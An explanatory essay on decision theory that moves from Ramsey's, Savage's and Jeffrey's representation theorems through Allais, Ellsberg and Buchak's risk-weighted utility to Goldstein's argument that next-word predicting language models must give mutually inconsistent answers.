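The storm can now play the part of a fair coin. An outcome that is exactly as good as the first prospect must have a utility halfway between those of sun and snow. Finding more midpoints in the same way produces a scale as fine as the observer likes, and this scale can then be used to measure the agent's credence in any proposition P, including propositions the agent does care about. If the agent is indifferent between getting Z for certain and getting X if P is true and Y if it is false, then

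credence in P = [U(Z) − U(Y)] / [U(X) − U(Y)]

where U stands for utility. With utilities of 10 for X, 2 for Y and 4.4 for Z, the credence is 2.4/8 = .3.

Ramsey wanted to show how to measure beliefs. He assumed from the outset that people choose whatever has the best expected consequences, which he considered a useful approximation to the truth. He gave no full proof of his theorem, because he thought this would be like "working out to seven places of decimals a result only valid to two". Bradley argues that one of Ramsey's assumptions is inconsistent with the rest of his framework. Bradley replaces it with the assumption that, for any propositions P and Q, P could come true in circumstances that would make it exactly as good as Q, so some circumstances would spoil even something that is very good on average.

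Leonard Savage published the best-known theorem of this kind in 1954. He distinguishes states of the world, which the agent cannot control, from outcomes, which the agent cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, assigns a miserable walk to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. An agent reveals which of two events it finds more likely by choosing which one to stake a prize on. Someone who would rather win a prize if a coin lands heads than if it lands tails must think heads more likely.

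Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts obey six axioms, those preferences determine a single probability function and a utility function that is unique except for its scale and zero point. Such an agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility, calculated from these two functions.

Savage's most discussed axiom is the sure-thing principle, his counterpart to independence. It says that if two acts have the same outcome in some event, that outcome should not affect the choice between them. Suppose one ticket gives you a bottle of wine if Ann wins an election, another gives you a book if she wins, and both pay £5 if she loses. Someone who prefers the first ticket must still prefer it if both pay £500 when she loses. This is reasonable only if the choice of ticket does not change Ann's chances of winning. If choosing the book ticket made her defeat more likely,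 the £500 would be a good reason to switch to it. Savage's states must therefore be independent of the acts. A smoker deciding whether to quit cannot use "I live to 80" as a state, because smoking makes living to 80 less likely.

Savage also assumes state-independence: the agent ranks outcomes the same way in every state. Lemonade may be better than cocoa on a hot day and worse on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" is too vague to be an outcome, though "I drink lemonade in hot weather" may be specific enough. A related axiom requires that the size of the prize not affect which event the agent would rather bet on.

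However, Savage's axioms allow an agent to rank outcomes the same way in every state but care more about them in some states than in others. Suppose someone is indifferent between a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and a ticket that pays £10 if it does not. If £10 is worth the same to them in any weather, their credence in rain is .5. But if money is worth three times as much to them when it rains, perhaps because they need taxis, their credence in rain is .25, since .25 × 3 = .75 × 1. We can infer only the product of probability and utility from their choices. Savage's probability function is unique only if we assume that an outcome has the same utility in every state. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that the standard theorems cannot correctly describe agents whose utilities depend on the state, and that people are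 arguably such agents.

The theorem also needs a very rich set of acts. Every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, so the agent must have preferences about an act that leads to a miserable wet walk even if it does not rain, and even about one that leads to "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Another axiom requires events so improbable that adding a terrible outcome in one of them would not reverse a preference. A long series of coin tosses would supply such events, because each toss halves the probability of any particular sequence. Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states, although *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* mentions similar results for finitely many states. Assumptions like these make it possible to measure credences and utilities, but it is hard to see why a rational agent would have to satisfy them.

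Even if an agent satisfies every axiom, the theorem proves only that the agent's preferences match those of a possible maximiser of expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg note that one could likewise represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain act would do so, yet he still prefers the act that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the credences and utilities he had before the blow, because it derives them from his preferences alone. Ruling out such a split between preferences and desires would require an extra claim about psychology, which the theorem does not prove.

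### Preferences among propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory doesn't need Savage's artificial acts, such as a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather. The agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", each with the probability the agent actually gives it. In *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967), the mathematician Ethan Bolker explained under what conditions such a ranking yields both credences and utilities.

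Bolker's theorem assumes completeness, transitivity, a form of continuity and two further axioms, which Broome explains in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (1990). The first, averaging, requires that if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" ranks between them, as "Ann or Bob wins" ranked between a win for Ann and a win for Bob.

The second axiom, impartiality, makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose a voter would be equally pleased if Ann or Dora won, and less pleased if Bob won. If the voter is indifferent between "Ann or Bob wins" and "Dora or Bob wins", then Ann and Dora must be equally likely to win. If Dora were more likely to win than Ann, Bob would have less weight in the average for "Dora or Bob wins", and the voter would prefer that option. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result with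 any third candidate whom the voter likes more or less than Ann and Dora. Jeffrey admitted that "the axiom is there because we need it".

The theorem also assumes that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones without end. It then guarantees a probability function P and a desirability function V that together fit the agent's ranking. As before, V is the ratio of P × V to P, both of which are additive.

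But the same ranking can also fit other credences. On the scale where a tautology has a desirability of 0, the following functions fit it equally well:

P′(X) = P(X) × (cV(X) + 1)

V′(X) = V(X) / (cV(X) + 1)

Here c can be any number for which cV(X) + 1 is positive for every proposition X in the ranking. Multiplying the two equations gives P′ × V′ = P × V. P′ is additive because it is the sum of P and c times P × V, which are both additive. The tautology still has a probability of 1, since its desirability is 0. V′ ranks the propositions in the same order as V.

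Suppose an agent has credence .5 in X and assigns a desirability of 1 to X and −1 to not-X. If c is .5, then cV + 1 is 1.5 for X and .5 for not-X. The credence in X becomes .5 × 1.5 = .75, and the desirabilities of X and not-X become 1/1.5 = 2/3 and −1/.5 = −2. If c is −.5, the credence in X becomes .25 and the desirabilities become 2 and −2/3.

| c | Credence in X | Desirability of X | Credence in not-X | Desirability of not-X |
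|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .5 | 1 | .5 | −1 |
| .5 | .75 | 2/3 | .25 | −2 |
| −.5 | .25 | 2 | .75 | −2/3 |

In the second row, the agent expects X and would be very disappointed without it, while in the third row, the agent thinks X is less likely than not-X and would be delighted by it. Yet the preferences are the same in every row, as long as all the desirabilities on the original scale, including those of more specific propositions, lie between −2 and 2.

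The preferences do determine some of the agent's credences. If a proposition is exactly as good as a tautology, its desirability is 0, and the formula leaves its probability unchanged. An example would be the proposition that a coin lands heads, when the agent has no stake in the toss.

The freedom disappears if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit. If c were positive, cV(X) + 1 would be negative for a sufficiently bad proposition, and if c were negative, cV(X) + 1 would be negative for a sufficiently good one. So c must be 0, which makes the agent's credences unique and its desirabilities unique up to their scale and zero point, as in Savage's theory. Broome notes that Jeffrey gives a condition for preferences to be unlimited in this way, but finds it hard to see intuitively what the condition means.

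The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two other ways to make the credences unique. James Joyce adds axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely than others, so the credences no longer have to come from preferences alone. Richard Bradley extends the preference ranking to conditionals, such as "if it rains, the match is off". Joyce does not regard the original lack of uniqueness as a defect, because he thinks reasonable conditions on someone's preferences should not be enough to settle what they believe. The lack of uniqueness is more troubling for economists who think only preferences can reveal beliefs, and it may be one reason they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory.

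### Tests on a limited number of choices

Savage's and Bolker's axioms apply to infinitely many preferences, but an observer sees only finitely many choices. Economists have therefore proved theorems about finite sets of data, and Andrews proposes using them to evaluate and train language models. A tester would give a model invented choice problems and check whether any credences and utilities could explain its answers. The tester would not need to know which answers are right. Andrews suggests assigning the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, because it is not clear that a model's answers in different roles ought to agree. The tester should also word the same problem in several ways and count any inconsistencies against the model.

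The economist Sydney Afriat proved one of these theorems in 1967. Suppose apples cost £2 each and loaves of bread cost £1, and a shopper spends £9 on four apples and one loaf. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends £9 on one apple and four loaves. Each week, the other week's basket would have cost only £6. The first purchase implies that the shopper prefers the basket with more apples, and the second implies the opposite. So no utility function on which more food is always better can explain both.

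The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference forbids contradictions like this one, including those that appear only in a longer chain of purchases. Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if every purchase in the set maximises the same utility function, one that increases with the amount of each good. Usually many such functions fit.

Andrews also discusses a score for how badly a set of purchases breaks the axiom. A rejected basket counts only if it cost no more than a certain fraction of what the shopper spent, and the score is the highest fraction at which no contradiction remains. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The shopper in the example scores 6/9, or about .67.

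Afriat's theorem yields a utility function but no credences. For choices under uncertainty, Andrews turns to a theorem that the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito published in 2015. The agent spends a series of budgets, at changing prices, on tickets that each pay out in one state of the world. Echenique and Saito prove that the purchases satisfy an axiom relating them to the prices if and only if one probability function and one utility function for money explain them all. The probability function must give every state a probability above zero, and the utility function must rise with the amount of money, but never at an increasing rate. If the purchases satisfy the axiom, no further test on them could show that they conflict with this kind of expected-utility maximisation.

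We need this third test because, as Andrews points out, a model can have coherent probabilities and rational preferences "but still fail to integrate them". Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of .6 and dry weather .4. It must spend its whole budget on rain tickets and dry tickets, each of which pays £3 if the forecast on it comes true.

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | Budget | Purchase |
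|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | £1 | £1 | £6 | 4 rain, 2 dry |
| Second choice | £1 | £2 | £13 | 3 rain, 5 dry |

The stated probabilities pass de Finetti's test because they add up to 1. The purchases pass Afriat's test because the first choice does not show that the agent preferred the first set of tickets to the second. At the first prices, the second set would have cost £8, which was more than the agent had.

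But the second purchase makes no sense for an agent that thinks rain more likely. Five rain tickets and three dry tickets would have cost £11 instead of £13, and would have put the larger prize on the more likely event. No other credences would explain both purchases either. The first purchase is reasonable only if the agent thinks rain is at least as likely as dry weather, because it could have bought two rain tickets and four dry ones for the same £6. The second is reasonable only if the agent thinks dry weather is more likely.

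Andrews proposes a score for Echenique and Saito's axiom too, which ignores small differences between payoffs. The two purchases in the example score 0.6 out of 1. The test only covers outcomes that are sums of money, and as of August 2026 Andrews knew of nobody who had applied it to a language model.

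## Probabilistic belief without expected-utility preferences

The agent buying rain and dry tickets went wrong because no single set of credences could explain both purchases. But an agent can use one coherent set of credences in every choice and still not maximise expected utility. The best-known example is the pair of choices Maurice Allais described in 1953.

### Allais's choices

A lottery has 100 numbered tickets, and you will draw one at random. You first choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D. The amounts in the table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rivals to expected utility.

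| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Most people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain. Most also prefer D to C, because they will probably win nothing either way and D has the larger prize. No utilities can produce both preferences. If U($1m) is the utility of a million dollars, preferring A to B requires

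U($1m) > .01 × U($0) + .10 × U($5m) + .89 × U($1m)

Subtracting .89 × U($1m) from both sides leaves

.11 × U($1m) > .01 × U($0) + .10 × U($5m)

Preferring D to C requires

.01 × U($0) + .10 × U($5m) + .89 × U($0) > .11 × U($1m) + .89 × U($0)

Subtracting .89 × U($0) from both sides now leaves the exact opposite of the previous result.

The axiom these preferences violate is independence. A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1–11, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. By independence, tickets on which two options pay the same should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D.

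People who make the popular choices can still give every ticket its correct probability of .01 and obey all the probability axioms. Independence is an additional requirement on preferences.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Risk and Rationality*, a book by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lists three possible responses: reject expected utility theory, call the popular preferences irrational, or redescribe the options so that the conflict disappears. On one possible redescription, someone who chooses B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing and also regrets having turned down a certain million, while someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 has no such regret. The two outcomes can then have different utilities, which removes the contradiction.

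The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two worries about this strategy. If any difference can count as a difference in outcome, every set of preferences satisfies the theory. The strategy can also require preferences about impossible options. Savage's theory allows any outcome in any state, so "a million dollars and the comfort of having been certain of it" could be the prize on ticket 1 alone, with nothing on the other 99. Bradley and Stefánsson avoid such options by using Jeffrey's theory. They let the desirability of winning nothing depend on what the agent would have won by choosing differently.

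### Theories that keep the probabilities

In 1992 the economists Mark Machina and David Schmeidler showed how to infer an agent's credences from preferences that violate independence. They called an agent probabilistically sophisticated if it has a single probability function and compares options only by the probability each gives to each outcome. Someone who makes Allais's popular choices can meet this condition. They would not mind, for instance, if the worthless ticket in B were number 57 instead of number 1.

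Machina and Schmeidler replaced Savage's sure-thing principle with an axiom about where to put the better of two prizes. If an agent prefers having the better prize on tickets 2–11 and the worse one on ticket 1 to the reverse, the axiom requires it to keep that preference whatever the two prizes are and whatever the remaining tickets pay. Together with Savage's other main axioms, this fixes a unique probability function. These axioms don't determine how the agent gets from probabilities to preferences. Maximising expected utility is one way, and Allais proposed another, which adjusts a gamble's expected utility for how spread out and how lopsided its possible utilities are.

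One motive for a rule other than maximizing expected utility is that people can dislike risk for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate more than one cup. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first, but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by saying that a second cup adds less utility than the first, which is false of the drinker who would enjoy both cups equally.

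That kind of explanation also has strange results for large sums. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if an expected-utility maximiser would refuse a coin toss to win $110 or lose $100, however rich they were, they must also refuse a coin toss that could lose them $1,000, however much they could win. They would refuse the first bet at every level of wealth only if the utility of an extra dollar fell by at least one eleventh over each $210, which is so fast that even unlimited winnings would add too little utility to make up for losing $1,000.

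A cautious agent might instead give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would give them. But shrinking the probability of each outcome separately, for example by squaring it, can make the agent reject a gamble for something worse than any of its possible outcomes. If a gamble has even odds of outcomes worth 99 and 100 in utility, squaring each probability gives it a value of .25 × 99 + .25 × 100 = 49.75, so the agent would prefer a certain 50.

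Rank-dependent utility, a family of theories that includes one John Quiggin published in 1982, avoids this by making an outcome's weight depend on its place in the order from worst to best. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility generalises Quiggin's theory. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, its value is

U(worse) + r(p) × [U(better) − U(worse)]

The agent is sure to get at least the worse outcome, so that outcome's value counts in full. The possible improvement is weighted by r(p), where r is the agent's risk function. This function never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1.

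Suppose an agent's risk function is r(p) = p², and a fair coin toss leads to an outcome worth 100 or one worth 0. The gamble's expected utility is .5 × 100 + .5 × 0 = 50. Its risk-weighted utility is 0 + .5² × (100 − 0) = 25, so the agent would swap it for anything certain to be worth more than 25, even though its credence in heads is still .5. If the outcomes were instead worth 99 and 100, the risk-weighted utility would be 99 + .5² × (100 − 99) = 99.25, which sensibly falls between the two.

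Other risk functions describe other attitudes to risk. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, gives the square root of p as an example of a risk-seeking function, which would make the first coin toss worth about 71. The post also notes that Buchak's formula reduces to expected utility when r(p) = p.

With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the utility of the worst one. For each step up to a better outcome, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that outcome. Suppose $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 100 and 200. Option B has a .99 chance of at least $1 million and a .10 chance of $5 million, so with r(p) = p² its value is .99² × 100 + .10² × 100 = 99.01. The other values are calculated the same way.

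| | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 109 | 99.01 |
| C | 11 | 1.21 |
| D | 20 | 2 |

An expected-utility maximiser with these utilities would choose B and D. The risk-weighted agent chooses A and D, as most people do.

Buchak's theory has its own representation theorem, which uses Machina and Schmeidler's axiom and a weakened form of the sure-thing principle. From suitable preferences, the theorem derives a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and utilities that are unique except for their scale and zero point. The theory can therefore distinguish between the two coffee drinkers. As Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is enough for rational preferences but denies that rationality requires it, and so does not recommend caution to everyone.

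### Objections to Buchak

According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, nearly all the objections that Buchak answers in the book accuse risk-sensitive agents of being inconsistent or of choosing poor means to their ends. The most widely discussed objection is that such agents will not stick to their own plans.

The agent in the table prefers A to B. Suppose it can find out for free, before choosing, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is not, the agent wins $1 million whichever option it picks. If it is, the agent must choose between a certain $1 million, worth 100, and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, now worth (10/11)² × 200, or about 165. It will take the gamble. But always gambling when the ticket is one of the first eleven amounts to choosing B, which the agent liked less at the start. So it would pay a little not to be told. An expected-utility maximiser would have no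 reason to refuse the information.

The agent could avoid the switch by sticking with A and ignoring what it learned, but it would then be turning down a gamble it now prefers. Buchak, who also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, describes two general ways to defend a rival to expected utility theory, by denying that it has the alleged consequence or by arguing that the consequence is acceptable. The second defense seems open to Buchak. The news would lead the agent to take a gamble that might leave it with nothing, and an agent that cares especially about the worst outcomes has some reason to avoid that.

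Buchak's more basic reply is that credences and utilities alone do not determine what an agent should prefer. The agent must also decide how much weight to give worse outcomes relative to better ones. One could think of this as dividing concern among the agent's possible future selves, some luckier than others.

*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), from the same series of blog posts, objects that a risk-weighted agent's preferences do not match its own estimates of what its acts are worth. If an act's outcomes are 100 and 0, each with credence .5, the natural estimate of its worth is 50, but the agent with r(p) = p² prefers a certain 30. The objection comes close to deriving expected utility from probability, since there are good arguments that an agent's estimate of a quantity should be the average weighted by its own credences. However, someone can accept 50 as the best estimate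 and still mind how far the result might fall below it. The objection therefore also needs the premise that an agent should prefer whatever it estimates to be better, which does not follow from the probability axioms.

James Joyce pressed a further difficulty, about Dutch books, in a commentary on the book. Suppose each extra cent is worth the same to the agent. With r(p) = p², it will pay at most 25 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and at most 25 cents for one that pays $1 on tails. Anyone who read its credences off these prices would put them at .25 each, for a total of .5, when each is actually .5. If the agent owned both tickets and considered each on its own, a bookmaker could buy the pair for 50 cents and collect a dollar.

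An agent that considers everything it owns will avoid this loss. While it holds both tickets, it is certain of a dollar. Selling one would leave it with a ticket worth 25 cents to it, so it will ask at least 75 cents for the first. The two sales together then bring in at least a dollar. So the example shows that we can infer an agent's credences from its prices only if we assume something about its attitude to risk, not that the agent's credences are incoherent.

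In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to Joyce and to Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, who doubt that Buchak's theory accounts for Allais's choices. The theory applies to outcomes that specify everything the agent cares about. A million dollars is not such an outcome, because its owner might still fall ill or lose all the money. Once the description of A includes those risks, A no longer guarantees a good life, and it is harder to explain a preference for A with the risk function. If Thoma and Weisberg are right, the theory is less appealing as an account of what people do, but it would still describe agents with coherent credences who do not maximise expected utility.

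### Ellsberg's urn

Preferences can also be orderly when no probability function fits them. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a ball drawn at random is red than if it is black. But they would also rather win $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow.

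With a single probability function, the first preference would require red to be more probable than black. The second would require P(black) + P(yellow) to be greater than P(red) + P(yellow), and so black to be more probable than red. This holds whatever their utilities, as long as they prefer $100 to nothing, so these people are not even probabilistically sophisticated.

Yet a simple rule can rank all four bets consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example where red has a weight of 1/3, black 1/9, "red or yellow" 4/9 and "black or yellow" 2/3. If yellow also has a weight of 1/9, the separate weights for black and yellow add up to only 2/9, much less than the 2/3 for "black or yellow", which reflects a dislike of unknown odds. Another rule is to rank each bet by its lowest expected utility across all possible mixtures of balls in the urn. This also ranks red above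 black, and "black or yellow" above "red or yellow".

### What a representation shows about a mind

Suppose now that an agent's preferences do obey the axioms. It is easy to run together three claims about such an agent:

- It can be represented as maximising expected utility.
- It does maximise expected utility, calculated from its actual credences and utilities.
- It ought to maximise expected utility.

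A representation theorem proves only that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be described as maximizing expected utility. Easwaran notes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014) that people who apply decision theory often start with probabilities and utilities and work out what to choose, but the usual justifications for the theory start with preferences and derive the probabilities and utilities from them. Lyle Zynda showed that the same preferences can be represented by more than one set of numbers.

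Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, takes an agent whose preferences maximise expected utility with a probability function P, and describes the same agent with a different measure of belief:

b = 9P + 1

This runs from 1 for a contradiction to 10 for a tautology, and it breaks the probability axioms. The walker with the umbrella has a credence of .6 in rain, so b is 6.4 for rain and 4.6 for no rain, and these add up to 11 although "rain or no rain" gets only 10. The walker also needs a new rule of choice, which is to multiply each outcome's utility by b, subtract the utility once, and add up the results:

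- take the umbrella: (6.4 × 5 − 5) + (4.6 × 5 − 5) = 45
- leave the umbrella: (6.4 × 0 − 0) + (4.6 × 10 − 10) = 36

These are nine times the expected utilities of 5 and 4, and the new rule always ranks options in the same order as the old one. We therefore cannot tell from the walker's preferences whether the walker has probabilistic credences and maximises expected utility, or has Zynda's degrees of belief and follows Zynda's rule.

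The usual description is simpler because its rule has no extra subtraction. That is a good reason to use it, but it may not be a reason to think it truer. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that Zynda's two descriptions attribute the same state of mind to the agent, much as two scales can describe the same length. We could record the length of a 2-metre plank as 10², or 100, and that of a 3-metre plank as 10³, or 1,000. To find their total length laid end to end, we would then multiply instead of adding, and get 100,000, but the planks would be the same. On this view, a rational agent's credences need a structure that a probability function can represent, though other functions may represent it too.

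But some alternatives attribute different beliefs to someone who makes the same choices. Suppose one walker has a credence of .25 in rain and maximises expected utility, while another has a credence of .4 and follows Buchak's rule, with r(.4) = .25 and r(.6) = .75. For any act that turns out better if it rains, the second walker gives rain a weight of r(.4) = .25. For any act that turns out better if it stays dry, she gives dry weather a weight of r(.6) = .75, which leaves .25 for rain. If rain is the only thing they are unsure about and they share the same utilities, the two walkers will agree on every choice, even though the second thinks rain is much more likely than the first does.

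The simplest account of the second walker's choices would leave out the risk function and get the credence wrong. To find the mistake, we would have to look at something other than choices, such as the forecast the walker just read or what they say about the weather. Elliott argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that choices leave beliefs and desires radically undetermined, and agrees with David Lewis that adding the agent's sensory evidence does not solve the problem.

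Lewis's remedy was to add principles that the theorem does not supply. Besides fitting the agent's behaviour, an interpretation should make the agent's beliefs reasonable in the light of the evidence. It should also attribute beliefs with natural contents rather than contrived ones, such as beliefs about rain rather than beliefs about "rain before 2050 or snow after it". These principles could favour .4 for the second walker, if that was the forecast. If P and b represent the same credences, there is no difference between them for the principles to settle.

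Zynda concluded instead that, at most, the real features of belief are those that all the alternative measures share. This seems to leave only the order in which an agent ranks propositions by likelihood. Meacham and Weisberg object that we need more than an order. It takes no thought to decide whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but it takes some to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being aliens. This seems to be because the gap in confidence is much larger in the first case. With only an order, we also couldn't say that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

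Meacham and Weisberg deny that representation theorems can tell us what an agent's credences and utilities are. Anyone who disagrees must claim that the numbers a theorem produces are the agent's real credences and utilities, either as an empirical fact or by definition. The empirical claim conflicts with the evidence about people. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is the same. Psychologists have also found that people regularly violate both independence and transitivity. Rank-dependent theories and others like them predict human choices better than expected utility theory does, though some economists still defend it.

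A more cautious claim is that the numbers would be correct for anyone whose preferences obeyed the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg reply that nobody has observed such people, so we have no evidence about how their minds would work. They might follow some other rule of choice that happened to give the same results.

If the claim is instead true by definition, it has two awkward consequences. Most people have no credences or utilities in the defined sense, because their preferences break the axioms. And anyone who does have them maximises expected utility automatically, so it is pointless to tell them that they should. Some philosophers are more hopeful, including interpretationists, who hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be interpretable as having them. *Representation Theorems and the Grounds of Intentionality* (Elliott 2015) defends an important role for the theorems in explaining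 what credences and utilities are.

### From preferences to a requirement

Even if rational preferences obey the axioms, and agents with such preferences can be represented as maximising expected utility, it does not follow that rational agents must maximise it. Meacham and Weisberg show this with the example of Jones, who assigns the highest expected utility to drinking a glass of fine whisky but prefers to pour it down the sink, and does so. As long as these preferences fit those of some possible puritan, Jones meets every requirement in the argument while acting against his own credences and utilities.

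The argument would work with the added premise that the represented credences and utilities are always the agent's real ones, but Meacham and Weisberg have just rejected that claim. The argument does support the weaker conclusion that agents should choose as if they maximised expected utility, but this only restates the starting assumption that their preferences should obey the axioms.

David Christensen tried to reach a conclusion about credences by replacing the rejected premise with a requirement on preferences. An agent more confident of B than of A ought to prefer winning a prize if B is true to winning the same prize if A is true. He argued that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, only a probability function can satisfy this requirement, so rational credences must be probabilities.

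Meacham and Weisberg answer that many other functions satisfy it too, because it concerns only which proposition the agent is more confident of. One of their examples replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Probabilities of .4, .5 and .6 become about −.33, 0 and .5. The new numbers are in the same order, so the agent still prefers to win the prize if the more likely proposition is true. But some of the numbers are negative, and they do not add up as probabilities do.

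Combining Christensen's requirement with Zynda's view of belief would support some rules about how people rank propositions by likelihood. The main one is that adding the same alternative to two propositions, each incompatible with it, must not change which is likelier. For example, if Ann has a better chance of winning an election than Bob, "Ann or Dora wins" must be likelier than "Bob or Dora wins". People who make Ellsberg's popular choices break this rule if their bets reflect what they find likely. Meacham and Weisberg think the rule is more plausible than the preference axioms in the argument for it, so the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the rule.

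They recommend defending the rules of decision theory as philosophers defend ethical claims, by weighing their advantages and disadvantages and comparing them with considered judgements about cases. On that approach, the appeal of A and D counts against requiring everyone to maximise expected utility, and the risk-weighted agent's wish to avoid free information counts in favour of that requirement.

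## The argument that next-word predictors must be incoherent

People who make Allais's popular choices, like Buchak's risk-weighted agents, can still have transitive preferences and coherent credences. Goldstein argues that a language model cannot meet even these two conditions. His argument appears in a 2024 manuscript that PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers' work, still listed without a journal in June 2026. The argument relies on elementary logic, the addition rule for probabilities and transitivity, so someone can't dismiss it by rejecting the more disputed axioms about gambles.

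The argument has five premises:

1. A language model produces a probability distribution over possible continuations, and the system picks its output from that distribution, either greedily or by sampling.
2. An ideally rational model has semantically coherent token probabilities.
3. The model is uncertain how likely things are and which options it prefers, so it spreads its token probabilities over several answers.
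4. It answers each question in a new conversation, with no record of its other answers.
5. Its answers show what it believes and prefers.

Goldstein concludes that the model's answers to different questions will conflict, and gives examples with yes-or-no answers, forecasts and choices.

### Semantic coherence

A model is semantically coherent if its token probabilities for answers follow from a single probability distribution over what the sentences mean. If it gives "yes" a probability of .4 after "Is A true?", it must give "no" .4 after "Is A not true?" and "yes" .4 after any other wording of the original question. If B is incompatible with A and also gets .4, "yes" must get .8 after "Is A or B true?". A model that gave "yes" a probability of .8 for A, .8 for B and 1 for "A and B" would not be semantically coherent, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of its parts.

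Real models also give some probability to replies like "Your question is strange". Goldstein sets these aside with a method from *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024). The method adds up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, from "yes" to "I couldn't agree more", and divides the total by the probability of either agreeing or disagreeing. If a model gives .36 to agreeing, .54 to disagreeing and .1 to everything else, its credence on this measure is .36/.9 = .4.

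Goldstein gives two reasons for thinking that ideal rationality requires semantic coherence. The first, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that reasoning with sentences reliably leads from truths to truths only if it respects what the sentences mean. The second is that failures of semantic coherence look like defects. For example, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" GPT-4 had this problem much less often than GPT-3, and an ideally rational model would presumably not have it at all.

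The requirement also makes Goldstein's conclusion more surprising. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) had already predicted that language models would be open to Dutch books, partly because ChatGPT failed to recognise when two sentences meant the same thing. A better model might not make that mistake, but Goldstein claims that its answers will still conflict.

### Yes-or-no answers

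Suppose a model gives Ann and Bob each a .4 chance of winning an election, and the other candidates a combined .2 chance. If the model is semantically coherent, its token probabilities will be as follows.

| Question | "Yes" | "No" | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Ann win? | .4 | .6 | No |
| Will Bob win? | .4 | .6 | No |
| Will Ann or Bob win? | .8 | .2 | Yes |

The three greedy answers cannot all be true. If Ann or Bob wins, one of the two "no" answers is wrong, and if neither wins, the "yes" is wrong. So exactly two answers will be right whatever happens. If its answers had to be consistent, the model could do no better than to pick Ann or Bob as the winner and answer all three questions accordingly, which would get only .4 + .6 + .8 = 1.8 right on average.

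The conflict comes from reducing each credence to a yes or a no. A person who had the same credences and always gave the more likely answer would contradict themselves too. Philosophers disagree about whether this is irrational. Timothy Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know. Nobody can know every claim in an inconsistent set, so the model's answers break this rule. Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern think a rational speaker may give their best guess, which would allow the model's answers. Goldstein doesn't take a side and uses the example to prepare for the ones about bets and preferences.

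This kind of inconsistency is very hard to avoid. If a complete list of incompatible possibilities is detailed enough that each has a probability below one half, the greedy answer is "no" for every item, but "yes" when the question is whether one of them is true. To avoid this, a model would have to give more than half of its probability to a single complete account of everything it could be asked about. All its answers would then agree with that account, but no sensible forecaster is that confident.

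However, highly probable answers conflict only in large sets. At most two of three inconsistent statements can be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 2, and at least one must have a probability of 2/3 or less. If every answer has a probability above .99, an inconsistent set must contain more than 100 answers. A lottery with 1,000 tickets produces such a set, because the model will say of each ticket that it won't win and also say that some ticket will.

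When its answers are sampled, the model will sometimes contradict itself even on a single question. If asked twice whether Ann will win, it gives different answers with probability 2 × .4 × .6 = .48. But sampling doesn't always make a model less coherent than greedy selection does, contrary to Goldstein's claim. Sampled answers to the three questions in the table conflict about 54 per cent of the time, whereas the greedy answers always conflict.

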